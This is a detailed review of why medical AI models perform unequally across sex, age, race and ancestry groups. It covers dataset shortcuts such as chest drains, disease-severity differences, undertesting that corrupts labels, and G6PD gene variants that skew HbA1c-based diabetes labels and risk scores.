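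For most combinations of disease and dataset, the results did not follow the expected pattern of models doing better on whichever sex made up most of the training data. Models detected pneumothorax better in men on the NIH dataset, whatever the training mix, but better in women on CheXpert.

The team then cut off the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. Accuracy fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. They also trained pneumothorax models on equal numbers of men and women from one collection and tested them on the other. A large gap appeared only when the test images came from NIH, whichever collection was used for training. Anatomy is unlikely to be the main cause of a gap that changes direction between hospitals. Weng and colleagues concluded that unknown features of the datasets were responsible.

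An experiment of this kind can show that group counts are not the whole cause of a gap, but it can't identify the hidden factor. Differences in image quality, other illnesses or treatment could all leave a gap at every mix of groups in the training data. So could wrong labels, and there is good evidence that these collections contain many. When Weng and colleagues picked an X-ray showing the disease for each patient who had one, instead of picking at random, measured performance rose considerably. They took this as a sign that many images labelled "no finding" do show disease.

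Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, describe a case in which a radiologist's report ruled out pneumonia, but the labelling software detected the word and recorded the disease as present. When two radiologists reviewed a sample of images from CheXpert and from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, they disagreed with a substantial number of the labels.

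In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) looked for a specific cause of the pneumothorax gap by examining which images the models got wrong. They again trained on equal numbers of men and women. They then clustered images by the model's internal features and compared the clusters where its predictions were best and worst. These clusters differed in how many images showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat pneumothorax.

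Earlier projects had asked radiologists and volunteers to mark the drains in some of the images. Their annotations show that drains were not equally common in men and women:

| X-rays that show a chest drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, patients with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, patients with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, patients without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

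The models gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with a drain, in both sexes and whether or not the patient had the condition. On NIH, this shortcut would help the model detect the disease in more of the ill men than the ill women. On CheXpert, it would help equally often among ill patients but cause more false alarms in men. Drains would therefore favour men on NIH and women on CheXpert, as in Weng's results.

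Olesen and colleagues tested the explanation on CheXpert. When drains were as common in each sex as they naturally were, AUC differed significantly between men and women (*p* < 0.001). When the researchers chose test images so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference was no longer significant (*p* > 0.1). They concluded that the drains caused a large part of the gap.

This is the most specific evidence from any of these experiments, but it has limits. A difference may exist even if it was not statistically significant, and the ten runs used to calculate the *p*-values included overlapping patients, so they were not fully independent. The best and worst clusters also differed in patients' other illnesses, which the team did not investigate further. The drain annotations excluded images on which the volunteers disagreed. For the NIH data, they covered only patients with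 pneumothorax, so the same test was not possible there.

Making drains equally common in the test set helps explain the gap, but it doesn't improve the model. Patients with a drain have usually been diagnosed already, so those without one need the model most, and they get lower scores. Balancing sex and diagnosis jointly wouldn't stop the model from using drains as a shortcut either.

It is also unclear why drains were more common in men. Rafferty and Rajan note that tubes and drains give models indirect signals of how ill a patient is, so the men may have had more severe disease. Doctors may also have treated men and women differently, or X-rayed them at different points in treatment.

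Olesen and colleagues found a second possible shortcut in models for atelectasis, in which part of a lung collapses or fails to inflate. They checked 100 images from each of the best and worst clusters for heart monitor cables. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the images in the worst cluster and 10% in the best. Among patients with atelectasis, they appeared in 50% of the images in the worst cluster and 99% in the best. The models therefore seem to use cables as a sign of the disease. The researchers suggested that this might explain a gap between the sexes in how well the models detect atelectasis, but they did not repeat the test with cables equally common in both sexes.

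### Sex and age in skin lesions

In skin cancer research, the result can depend heavily on what researchers balance. For *Risk of Training Diagnostic Algorithms on Data with Demographic Bias*, Abbasi-Sureshjani, Raumanns and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise melanoma, using 886 images of men's skin and 858 of women's. On 553 test images, its AUC was 0.90 for women and 0.76 for men. Patients under 60 supplied 62% of the training images, yet the network's AUC was 0.76 for them and 0.84 for older patients.

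The team suggested that lesions may be harder to diagnose in some groups. Men and women tend to get different subtypes of melanoma, and unrecorded factors such as skin colour or body hair might also matter. But the team did not make melanoma equally common in men and women, and gave no margins of error for the AUCs.

Researchers also tried penalising the network for internal features that revealed a patient's sex. The strongest penalty shrank the AUC gap between women and men from 0.14 to 0.05, but only by lowering the AUC for both, from 0.90 to 0.78 for women and from 0.76 to 0.73 for men.

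Some of the same researchers returned to the question in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, using many more images. They built seven training sets, ranging from all male to all female. In each one, they made benign and malignant lesions equally common and matched the ages of the men and women. Training on equal numbers of men and women removed the standard model's sex gap. The gap in the 2020 study may therefore have come from differences in age or diagnosis that the earlier study had not balanced, or from chance.

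Balancing the training images by age did not close the performance gap between younger and older patients. The researchers divided patients into five age brackets and trained models on mostly younger patients, mostly older patients, or equal numbers from each bracket. The youngest bracket, up to age 50, had the highest AUC every time, even when it supplied only 5% of the training images. The researchers think that wrinkles and changes in pigment hide the signs of cancer in older skin, in which case better balance would not solve the problem.

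This age gap is the reverse of the one from 2020, when the network did better on older patients. The tasks differed, since the earlier network had to detect only melanoma and the later ones any malignant lesion. The later team did not test for statistical significance, but the networks also did best on the youngest patients in a separate set of smartphone photographs from Brazil.

### Changing a group's share from 0% to 100%

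The models described so far were trained on labelled examples of disease. An anomaly detector is trained only on data from healthy people and flags whatever looks unusual. If those data include few women, it may flag healthy women as abnormal, so the mix of groups in the training data should matter a great deal.

Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, trained 1,560 anomaly detection models on chest X-rays from NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They varied the share of each sex, age group or race from 0% to 100% without changing the size of the training set. To score each group, they used a variant of the AUC that combines the true positive rate for all patients with the false positive rate for that group.

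Each group's score rose almost linearly with its share of the training data. The researchers could predict the scores at intermediate shares from those at 0% and 100%, with an average error of less than 0.01. Race was a partial exception, because the score for White patients depended much less on their share.

Balancing the training groups did not remove all the performance gaps. With equal numbers of men and women, the models still did significantly better on men in all three collections. On NIH, the scores were 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. Age gaps also remained, with the models doing better on younger patients in MIMIC-CXR and on older patients in the other two collections. Race was the only attribute for which the main type of model showed no significant gap after balancing.

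Men's and women's scores were closest when women made up 70% of the training data on CheXpert, 80% on MIMIC-CXR and 100% on NIH. The gap narrowed partly because men's scores fell. On average across the collections, going from half women to all women raised the women's score by about 0.045 and lowered the men's by about 0.025. The combined change of about 0.07 is smaller than the 0.11 gap on NIH.

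Chest drains are a less likely explanation here than in the pneumothorax models, because the researchers excluded X-rays with support devices. The researchers suggest that some groups may be inherently harder for the models to represent, or that the labels contain more errors for some groups. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

### Reweighting patients and collecting more data

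Balancing a dataset by discarding patients can leave too few to train a model well. In the Alzheimer's study, Klingenberg and colleagues dropped 141 of 573 people to match the sexes. They also wanted to test whether a model trained only on men would work better for men. For a fair comparison, they needed a mixed training set half the usual size, but accuracy fell so sharply with the smaller set that they abandoned the comparison.

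Developers can instead keep every patient and give more weight to the smaller groups. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* describes a test of this method on models that diagnose cancer from microscope images of tissue. The training data came mostly from White patients. In tests on more than 4,300 patients, the models were more accurate for White patients than for Black patients, by 3.7% for breast cancer subtypes, 10.9% for lung cancer subtypes and 16% for a mutation in brain tumours. Giving more weight to under-represented groups reduced these gaps only slightly.

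Starting from a foundation model, a large network trained on many images without disease labels, reduced the gap more than reweighting did, but some of it remained. This suggests that part of the problem was how the original models represented the tissue, which extra weight on the same few patients could not fix. Because reweighting adds no new patients, a gap that remains after it is weaker evidence of a hidden factor than a gap that remains when the groups have equal numbers of patients. Some groups in the study were also small.

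*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) proposes a way to tell when training on equal numbers from each group will be enough. The method trains a small network on samples of increasing size from each group, and then on the groups combined, to estimate how much data the model needs. If combining the groups makes the task no harder, the problem is probably that one group is under-represented, and the researchers recommend collecting balanced data. If the task gets harder, one group is probably more varied than the other. The researchers call this "complexity bias" and recommend collecting new data only from the more varied group.

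On chest X-rays, this approach narrowed the gaps in AUC between groups by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis, and it did better than training on balanced data. A gap that remains after balancing may therefore shrink with more data, if the added patients have kinds of cases that were rare in the original data. Adding these patients doesn't require knowing which hidden factor makes the group more varied.

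### Confounding built in on purpose

Researchers can also study confounding by creating it deliberately. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) did this in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, using heart ultrasound videos from two Californian medical centres. Their models predicted patients' race rather than a disease, to test whether a model that seems to recognise race is instead detecting something else that differs between the groups.

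The researchers divided patients into White and non-White and varied how strongly race correlated with sex in the training data. At 50%, half of each racial group were men. At 80%, men made up 80% of the White patients and 20% of the non-White patients. At 100%, all the White patients were men and all the non-White patients were women. The training set stayed the same size throughout. They then did the same with age, split at 65.

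As the confounding between race and age or sex grew, the AUC for predicting race rose from 0.53, barely better than chance, to 0.85, about as high as for age or sex. The AUC for predicting age or sex stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 however strongly they correlated with race. The models could detect age and sex in the videos but found little that revealed race directly.

A model that recognises sex can appear to recognise race only if sex and race are also correlated in the test data. A model that relies on a hidden confounder can therefore look accurate on patients from the same source as its training data but fail on patients from elsewhere, where the correlation is weaker.

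The researchers controlled only age and sex, but patients differ in many other ways. A simple statistical model given only a list of each patient's other illnesses, such as diabetes and kidney disease, predicted whether the patient was White with an AUC of 0.62, close to what the video models achieved on ordinary data from the same centre. Differences in health could therefore account for much of the video models' apparent ability to recognise race, though the comparison doesn't prove that the models detected those illnesses.

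A much newer study suggests that equal counts do little to remove such signals. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) reports how well models predict demographic groups from microscope images of tissue. Balancing the training data demographically lowered the average AUC from 0.828 to 0.822 for sex, from 0.733 to 0.726 for age group and from 0.662 to 0.644 for race. The drop for race was small but appeared in all 25 organs. The models recognised Black patients better than White patients, although White patients supplied more of the training data, so group size did not determine performance either.

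### Results from newer models

Gaps persist in newer models even after balancing, but the evidence is stronger for age and race than for sex. In the largest recent comparison, Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained models on a race-balanced set of 5,576 X-rays from each of five racial categories. Within hospitals, the false positive rate still differed significantly by race in 75 of these 78 models, compared with 146 of 156 models pretrained on the natural mix.

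The team also tested an untrained network with random weights. The simple classifiers built on its features had a median racial gap in false positive rate of 0.093, about the same as those built on the other networks. The mix of images used in pretraining is therefore unlikely to be the main source of the gap, though the unbalanced data used to train the final classifiers could still matter.

Lotfinia and colleagues' results for sex are harder to reconcile with the earlier chest X-ray studies. None of their models showed a significant sex difference in AUC on NIH, CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR. On a Spanish collection, 8 of 54 models did, and seven of those eight detected an enlarged heart better in women. Lotfinia and colleagues did not set the sex ratio, and their classifiers were simpler than Weng's, so their study does not directly repeat the earlier work. But their test allowed for chance differences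 in which patients were in the test set. Weng and Olesen mainly compared repeated training runs, which can make a gap seem more certain than it is.

Age gaps were more robust, with the AUC differing significantly by age within hospitals in 64 of the 117 main models. This is consistent with the skin-lesion and anomaly-detection results, although here too the researchers did not balance the training data by age.

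Newer models that learn from X-rays and written reports together also have gaps between groups. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, examined one trained without disease labels. It matched or beat radiologists' overall accuracy on three findings, but how often it missed disease varied more between groups than it did for the radiologists. In a separate test on the Spanish collection, the share of missed cases differed between men and women by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The researchers did not vary the training mix, so the study does not show whether balancing would close these gaps.

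*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) offers a reason why the results vary so much. Its hypothesis is that developers can predict how much a group's performance depends on its share of the training data by measuring how clearly the model's internal features separate that group from the others. The paper proves this under certain assumptions and supports it with experiments on a range of datasets and models. Developers could use this measurement to decide whether balancing is worth the cost before they collect more data. However, the paper warns that estimates from small samples can be wrong, and that companies could misuse the result to justify not collecting data from marginalised groups.

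## Patient records and differences in disease severity

A yes-or-no label marks both early and advanced disease as "ill". Hospital records often also include blood tests, visit dates and other diagnoses, which researchers have used to estimate how much severity differs between groups.

### How severity comes to differ

Before a scan or blood test can enter a dataset, a patient has to notice a problem and reach a doctor, who has to order the test or refer the patient to someone who will. Each step can take longer for some groups. Chiang, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities*, cite evidence that people use less healthcare when they live far from a hospital, lack insurance or distrust the health system. They also cite evidence that doctors' biased judgements can lead to later screening and fewer referrals for minority groups.

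If doctors order a scan for one group at the first mild symptom but for another only once symptoms are serious, the second group's scans will show more advanced disease, even if the disease develops in the same way in both. Petersen and colleagues point out that the groups' scans may also come from different equipment or different types of doctor, which can make differences in disease stage hard to separate from differences in image quality.

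Chiang and colleagues estimated the size of such delays from the records of 2,942 heart failure patients in a New York hospital system between 2012 and 2020. All had the same subtype, in which the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. The records contained no direct measure of severity, so the team inferred it from the share of blood pumped out, a hormone that rises as the heart comes under strain, blood pressure and heart rate. They assumed that severity changes in a straight line:

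*Z*<sub>*t*</sub> = *Z*<sub>0</sub> + *R* *t*,

where *Z*<sub>0</sub> is the severity at the first recorded visit, *R* is the rate of progression and *t* is the time since that visit. Their statistical model allowed both quantities to vary by racial or ethnic group. It also allowed some groups to visit less often than others at the same severity.

Black and Asian patients had more severe disease at their first visit than White patients, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. At the average rate of progression, this means Black patients arrived 3.0 years later in the course of the disease and Asian patients 3.8 years later. Black patients also saw healthcare providers 10% less often than White patients with equally severe disease.

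The team proved that a model that leaves out differences in initial severity will underestimate how ill the late-arriving groups are. Because each measurement is noisy, the model pulls each patient's estimate towards the average for all patients. If a group's typical patient is sicker than that average, the estimate is too low. When the researchers refitted their model without group differences, it placed fewer visits by Black and Hispanic patients in the most severe quarter of visits.

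The estimated delays depend on the assumption that equally severe disease produces the same measurements in every group. The paper acknowledges that without this assumption, the data could not distinguish late arrival from a group difference in the measurements themselves. The results also come from a single hospital system.

### Spectrum effects

Differences in severity matter for AI because they change how accurate a test appears. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) uses "spectrum effect" to mean the variation in a test's performance between groups of patients. It traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who warned that studies with too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent how a test performs in practice.

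Many diseases have no natural dividing line between ill and healthy. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 millimoles per litre. A small measurement error can move someone with a true value of 7.1 below the threshold, but not someone with a value of 12. The true positive rate therefore depends on how many ill people are close to the threshold.

Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a test for a disease affecting 20% of people. When values were spread continuously across the threshold, the test had a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%. When ill and healthy people formed two well-separated clusters, the rates were 98% and 1%. The disease was equally common in both simulations, so joint balancing would not have removed the difference.

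The mix of people without the disease also matters. The hormone that helps doctors diagnose heart failure can rise in kidney failure too, so a group with more kidney failure may have more false alarms.

Real tests show similar variation. In a study of an exercise test for coronary artery disease, a positive result was 17 times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it if their systolic blood pressure was 140 or lower, but only 3.8 times as common if it was higher. A review of 23 meta-analyses found that, in about a third of them, a test's accuracy had a statistically significant link to how common the disease was.

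A spectrum effect is not necessarily a mistake. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that an estimate from a narrow range of patients is still valid for patients of that kind. It is a mistake to apply the estimate to other patients, or to assume that a gap between two groups must come from the model treating them differently. In the earlier example, the gap between true positive rates of 88% and 74% was entirely a spectrum effect.

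### Equal risk scores, unequal illness

Patients with the same model score can also differ in disease severity. The best-known evidence concerns the commercial model that used healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the diagnoses, test results, costs and model scores of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital.

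The hospital automatically selected patients for extra care if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Blood tests are useful evidence here because they measure the body directly, whereas a count of diagnoses depends partly on how often people see a doctor.

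The model looked fair when judged against its own label, cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients had costs $1,801 a year lower than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

Balancing the training data by race and cost would not have solved the problem, because high-cost Black patients would still have been sicker than high-cost White patients. Removing race as an input would not have solved it either, because the model did not use race.

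To measure how much the choice of label matters, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

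The widely quoted rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5% comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The increase shows how unequal the original selection was.

### Severity that a standard grade missed

Even when a dataset records severity, the measure may be poor. Black patients in the United States report more pain from knee osteoarthritis than other patients whose X-rays show the same grade of damage. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, adds to their pain, or the grade doesn't reflect all the damage in the knee.

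In 2021, researchers tested these explanations by training a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from 25,049 knee X-rays, instead of teaching it to copy radiologists' grades. They then applied it to 1,295 other patients and calculated how much of the racial difference in pain remained after adjusting for each measure of severity:

| Adjustment | Remaining difference in pain, in points | Share of the difference explained |
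|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | – |
| Radiologists' standard grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Neural network's measure | 6.1 | 43% |

Much of the difference therefore seems to come from features visible in the knee that the standard grade leaves out. The network also predicted pain better than the standard grade within racial groups, so it was not simply recognising race. However, it explained only 16% of the overall variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not determine which features it used.

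A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial difference as the standard grade did, while networks trained on equally large but more diverse sets explained an average of 4.9 times as much. Including more patients from a group can help a model detect signs of disease that doctors do not record, provided that the label (here, the patient's own report of pain) reflects those signs.

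### Untested patients recorded as healthy

Unequal testing can make the label itself wrong. Developers often define a disease by a laboratory result and treat anyone without a result as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, express this as

recorded label = *y* × *t*,

where *y* is 1 if the patient has the disease and *t* is 1 if a doctor ordered the test. An ill patient without a test gets a label of 0. They call a group "undertested" if its members are less likely to get a test than equally high-risk members of another group.

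In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 100 severe and 100 mild cases. Doctors test 90% of the severe cases in both groups. They test 80% of the mild cases in one group but 40% in the other. A model detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones in both groups, whether or not a doctor tested the patient.

| | Well-tested group | Undertested group |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients recorded as ill | 170 | 130 |
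| Ill patients recorded as healthy | 30 | 70 |
| Severe share of recorded cases | 53% | 69% |
| True positive rate among recorded cases | 78.5% | 84.2% |
| True positive rate among all ill patients | 77.5% | 77.5% |

The model works equally well for both groups but appears to work better for the undertested one because mild cases are missing from its recorded cases. Joint balancing would not correct the labels of the 70 ill patients recorded as healthy.

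Chang, Sjoding and Wiens simulated how such labels affect training. They created two equally large groups with ten features per patient, trained models on the recorded labels and checked the predictions against the true labels. When doctors undertested the higher-risk group, the gap in AUC between the groups grew as more of that group's cases were missed. When doctors undertested the lower-risk group, the gap stayed at 0.01 or less, because that group had fewer cases to miss.

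Undertesting does not always create a gap between groups. If the groups have the same features and risks, a model cannot tell them apart, so the wrong labels affect its predictions for both equally. A model can still rank patients correctly if doctors mainly miss the lowest-risk cases, since higher-risk patients remain more likely to have a positive label. Gaps were larger when the groups had different signs of disease and doctors used one group's signs to decide whom to test.

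Hospital records suggest that testing rates differ between Black and White patients. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias in AI*, examined about 878,000 emergency visits at hospitals in Boston and Michigan. They matched about 236,000 of these visits, pairing Black and White patients of the same age and sex who had the same main complaint and the same triage score, a nurse's rating of how urgently someone needs care.

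| Test | Boston: White rate minus Black rate | Michigan: White rate minus Black rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin, a sign of heart damage | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

The absolute differences are small, but blood cultures are rare, so the gap in Boston meant that Black patients received about 8% fewer of them. The troponin result was in the opposite direction. The researchers could not tell whether doctors were testing Black patients too little or White patients too much, so the study does not show how many ill patients went unrecorded. *Black patients less likely to receive diagnostic testing in emergency department* (Gotkine, 2024) reports broadly similar evidence from a separate study, led from Johns Hopkins, of patients who left hospital with nonspecific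 diagnoses.

Training only on tested patients would avoid the wrong labels, but the model might then fail on the kinds of patient whom doctors rarely test. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a way to keep everyone in the dataset:

1. Train a disease model on the tested patients.
2. Train a second model to estimate how likely doctors are to test each patient, given the patient's features and group.
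3. Replace the "healthy" label of each untested patient with the disease model's estimate of that patient's risk.
4. Retrain the disease model to match these new labels, while also requiring its predicted risk multiplied by the probability of testing to fit the original record.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps until the predictions settle.

*Accounting for bias in medical data*, a University of Michigan paper, tests a correction for biased labels on simulated patients, half from each group, and on real intensive-care records with simulated decisions about who was tested for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The corrected model could tell patients with and without sepsis apart about 60% of the time. That is still poor for a diagnostic model, but it is about as good as a model trained on data in which every patient was equally likely to be tested. The uncorrected model did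 worse than random guessing.

The method assumes that, among patients whose other features are the same, group membership affects who gets tested but not who is ill. An unrecorded gene variant that raises one group's risk would violate this assumption. The method also cannot learn about types of patients that doctors never test.

### When severity hides a bias

A difference in case mix can also make a biased model look fair. In this illustration, the model is worse for Group 3 at both stages of the disease:

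| | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases detected | 90% | 95% |
| Mild cases detected | 50% | 60% |
| Severe share of ill patients | 80% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 82% | 74% |

The model appears to serve Group 3 better because more patients in that group have severe disease, which is easier to detect. If Group 4 had the same case mix as Group 3, its true positive rate would be 88%. Group 3's apparent 8-point lead therefore combines a 14-point advantage from case mix with a 6-point disadvantage from the model.

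Ferrante and Echeveste warn of this effect in groups that reach hospital late. They advise researchers to look especially carefully when a model does at least as well for an under-represented group as for others, and to record more than the presence or absence of disease whenever possible. A developer with only yes-or-no labels for Groups 3 and 4 might collect more data from Group 4, for which the model already works better.

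### Whether to adjust for severity

Comparing patients of equal severity separates the model's behavior from the effects of how patients reached the hospital. This distinction matters because developers can retrain a model but cannot make patients arrive earlier. The comparison also helps predict how the model will perform elsewhere, which the overall detection rate at one hospital does not show by itself. At a clinic where only 40% of Group 3's cases were severe, the model would detect 66% of the group's cases, compared with 82% at the original hospital.

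The objection is that severity may be a mediator. If unequal care causes Group 3's late diagnoses, the delay is part of the harm, and a comparison that holds severity constant omits that part. Suppose that 20% of patients with severe disease and 5% of those with mild disease die in both groups. With the case mixes above, 17% of Group 3's patients die, compared with 11% of Group 4's. Adjusting for severity reduces the difference to zero, even though earlier diagnosis would have saved some of Group 3's patients.

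*The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) makes a similar point about lending. A bank can appear fair by approving loans at equal rates for disabled and non-disabled people who would repay them. But if employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer of them will be able to repay, and the bank's measure doesn't account for that earlier unfairness.

Leaving out the adjustment does not fix this for a diagnostic model. Group 3's unadjusted true positive rate of 82% looks good partly because its patients arrived late. The rate also covers only patients who were scanned, so it leaves out anyone who died before diagnosis. To show unequal care, researchers need to report the stage at which each group is diagnosed, as Chiang and colleagues did for heart failure.

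It is often hard to tell whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. In the Boston emergency records, White patients were 9.1 percentage points more likely than Black patients to have a complete blood count before matching, and 1.7 points after it. Part of the original difference may have a medical explanation, since the typical White patient was nine years older. But nurses may give Black and White patients different triage scores for the same problem, in which case matching on the score could conceal unequal treatment. The researchers repeated the analysis without triage scores and got similar results.

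Some differences in testing between Black and White patients narrowed when Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues compared admitted patients only with other admitted patients, and discharged patients only with other discharged patients. However, White patients were more likely to be admitted even after matching. If doctors admit Black patients too rarely, and patients get more tests once admitted, then unequal admission contributes to unequal testing. The researchers therefore warn that the narrower differences do not necessarily mean less bias.

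The data alone may not answer such questions, so Kusner and Loftus recommend also using experiments and expert knowledge. For severity, that could mean finding out whether one group waits longer for referral, or whether its disease progresses faster even with equal care.

A developer deciding what to retrain most needs the adjusted comparison, which shows whether the model detects equally severe disease less often in one group. A hospital most needs the unadjusted comparison, which shows what share of each group's ill patients the model will miss there. Researchers can make both comparisons possible by publishing, for each group, the model's detection rate at each stage and the mix of stages.

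## Genetic and molecular differences between groups

Patients at the same stage of a disease can differ in their genes or in the mutations in their tumours. These differences can change a test result or the appearance of a tissue sample. If a genetic variant or mutation is more common in one demographic group and the dataset doesn't record it, it acts as a hidden confounder, and balancing the groups doesn't remove it.

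### Race, ancestry and gene variants

Self-reported race is the category a person chooses on a form. A gene variant is one version of a particular gene. Genetic ancestry is descent that researchers infer from DNA, usually from many variants. *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, an overview by the US health policy organisation KFF, describes race as a social and political classification. It notes that common racial categories correlate poorly with genetic ancestry, although some diseases are more common among people of certain ancestries.

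The gene *G6PD*, which codes for an enzyme that protects red blood cells, is an example of how loose the connections can be. Variants that weaken the enzyme are common where malaria is or was widespread, because they give some protection against severe malaria. In *Undiagnosed G6PD deficiency in Black and Asian individuals is prevalent*, Martin, Samuel and colleagues (2025) searched for two of these variants in the DNA of volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The table gives the share of men carrying each variant.

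| Self-reported ethnicity | Asahi variant | Mediterranean variant |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Black | 15.14% | 0.06% |
| Asian | 0.04% | 1.56% |

At these rates, a group-balanced dataset with 1,000 men from each row would include about 152 Black men, 16 Asian men and no White men who carry one of the variants. Balancing by ethnicity and diagnosis would not change the share of carriers within each combination of the two. Balancing by genetic ancestry would not make carriers equally common either, because ancestry only makes a variant more or less likely. Developers would need to record the variant itself, which medical records rarely contain. Fewer than 1 in 50 of the male carriers had a diagnosis of G6PD deficiency on file.

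Most people in the most affected group are not carriers. About 85% of the Black men had neither variant. The same racial category can also cover different populations in different countries. About 11% of copies of the gene among African Americans have the Asahi variant, compared with 15% among Black men in UK Biobank. Carrier rates also differ by sex because the gene is on the X chromosome. Men have one copy, so 11% of African American men would be carriers. Women have two, so about 20% would carry the variant on one copy and 1% on both.

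### A variant that changes a blood test

Doctors often diagnose diabetes with a blood test called HbA1c, which measures glucose indirectly. *Insights into the genetic aetiology of diabetes in Africa*, a review from April 2026, explains how a *G6PD* variant can mislead the test:

1. Glucose in the blood attaches to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen inside red blood cells.
2. A laboratory measures how much of the haemoglobin has glucose attached. The result normally reflects average blood glucose over the previous two to three months.
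3. The variant shortens the life of red blood cells, so their haemoglobin has less time to collect glucose.
4. The HbA1c result is too low, although the person's blood glucose is unchanged.

*Impact of common genetic determinants of Hemoglobin A1c on type 2 diabetes* (Wheeler, Leong and colleagues, 2017) provides the primary genetic evidence. The researchers combined data on up to 159,940 people without diabetes and found 60 variants associated with HbA1c. They classified 19 as acting through glucose and 22 as acting through red blood cells, and left the rest unclassified. The Asahi variant had by far the largest effect in African Americans, lowering HbA1c by 0.81 percentage points in men and by 0.68 points in women with two copies. A man with the variant whose result would otherwise be 7.0% would get about 6.2%, which is below the usual 6.5% threshold for diabetes, and would not be diagnosed.

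To check whether carriers simply had less glucose in their blood, the team measured fructosamine, which reflects blood glucose but does not depend on red blood cells. Carriers had lower HbA1c than expected from their fructosamine, while men without the variant had about the expected level.

Wheeler and colleagues estimated that, because of this variant, HbA1c screening would miss diabetes in about 650,000 African American adults, or 2.17% of all African American adults. For comparison, 13.45% had a diagnosis, and another 2.50% had undiagnosed diabetes that the standard threshold would detect. The researchers did not count confirmed cases. They calculated the estimate from HbA1c results in a national survey, assuming that 11% of gene copies had the variant and lowering the diagnostic threshold for carriers by the variant's average effect.

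A comparison with fasting glucose suggests that the variant explains only a small share of the diabetes cases that HbA1c misses. In five groups of participants, HbA1c missed 390 of the 767 people whose fasting glucose indicated undiagnosed diabetes. Adjusting for red-cell variants would have identified only four of the 68 African Americans it missed. *HbA1c underperforms in identifying abnormal glucose tolerance*, a January 2026 study of Africans living in America, notes that the test detects only about half of cases in sub-Saharan African countries and that the reason has been hard to establish.

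The variant can cause errors in an AI model in two ways. If developers define diabetes as an HbA1c of at least 6.5%, they will label some carriers with diabetes as healthy, and testing the model against labels made the same way would not reveal the error. If the model instead uses HbA1c as an input, it may underestimate carriers' risk.

Martin and colleagues demonstrated the second problem with QDiabetes, a conventional risk calculator that British doctors use. They imagined two Black men aged 40, one a carrier and the other not, with identical weight, smoking habits, family history and other risk factors. A version of the calculator without HbA1c gave both men a 48.6% risk of developing diabetes within ten years. The researchers then assigned each man a typical HbA1c for someone who later developed the disease, 6.2% for the non-carrier and 5.6% for the carrier. The version with HbA1c put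 their risks at 71% and 30%, respectively.

The pattern was similar in real patients. Among Black men who later developed diabetes, adding HbA1c reduced the calculator's true positive rate by 75.0% in carriers and 27.7% in non-carriers. Overall classification still improved in both groups because the calculator raised fewer false alarms, but the improvement was smaller in carriers.

Giving a model each patient's race would not solve this problem. A lower HbA1c threshold for all Black men would also apply to the large majority who are not carriers. It could make their diagnoses less accurate, because HbA1c can overestimate blood glucose in non-White people without G6PD deficiency, as Martin and colleagues note. Wheeler and colleagues suggest testing glucose directly or setting thresholds by genotype.

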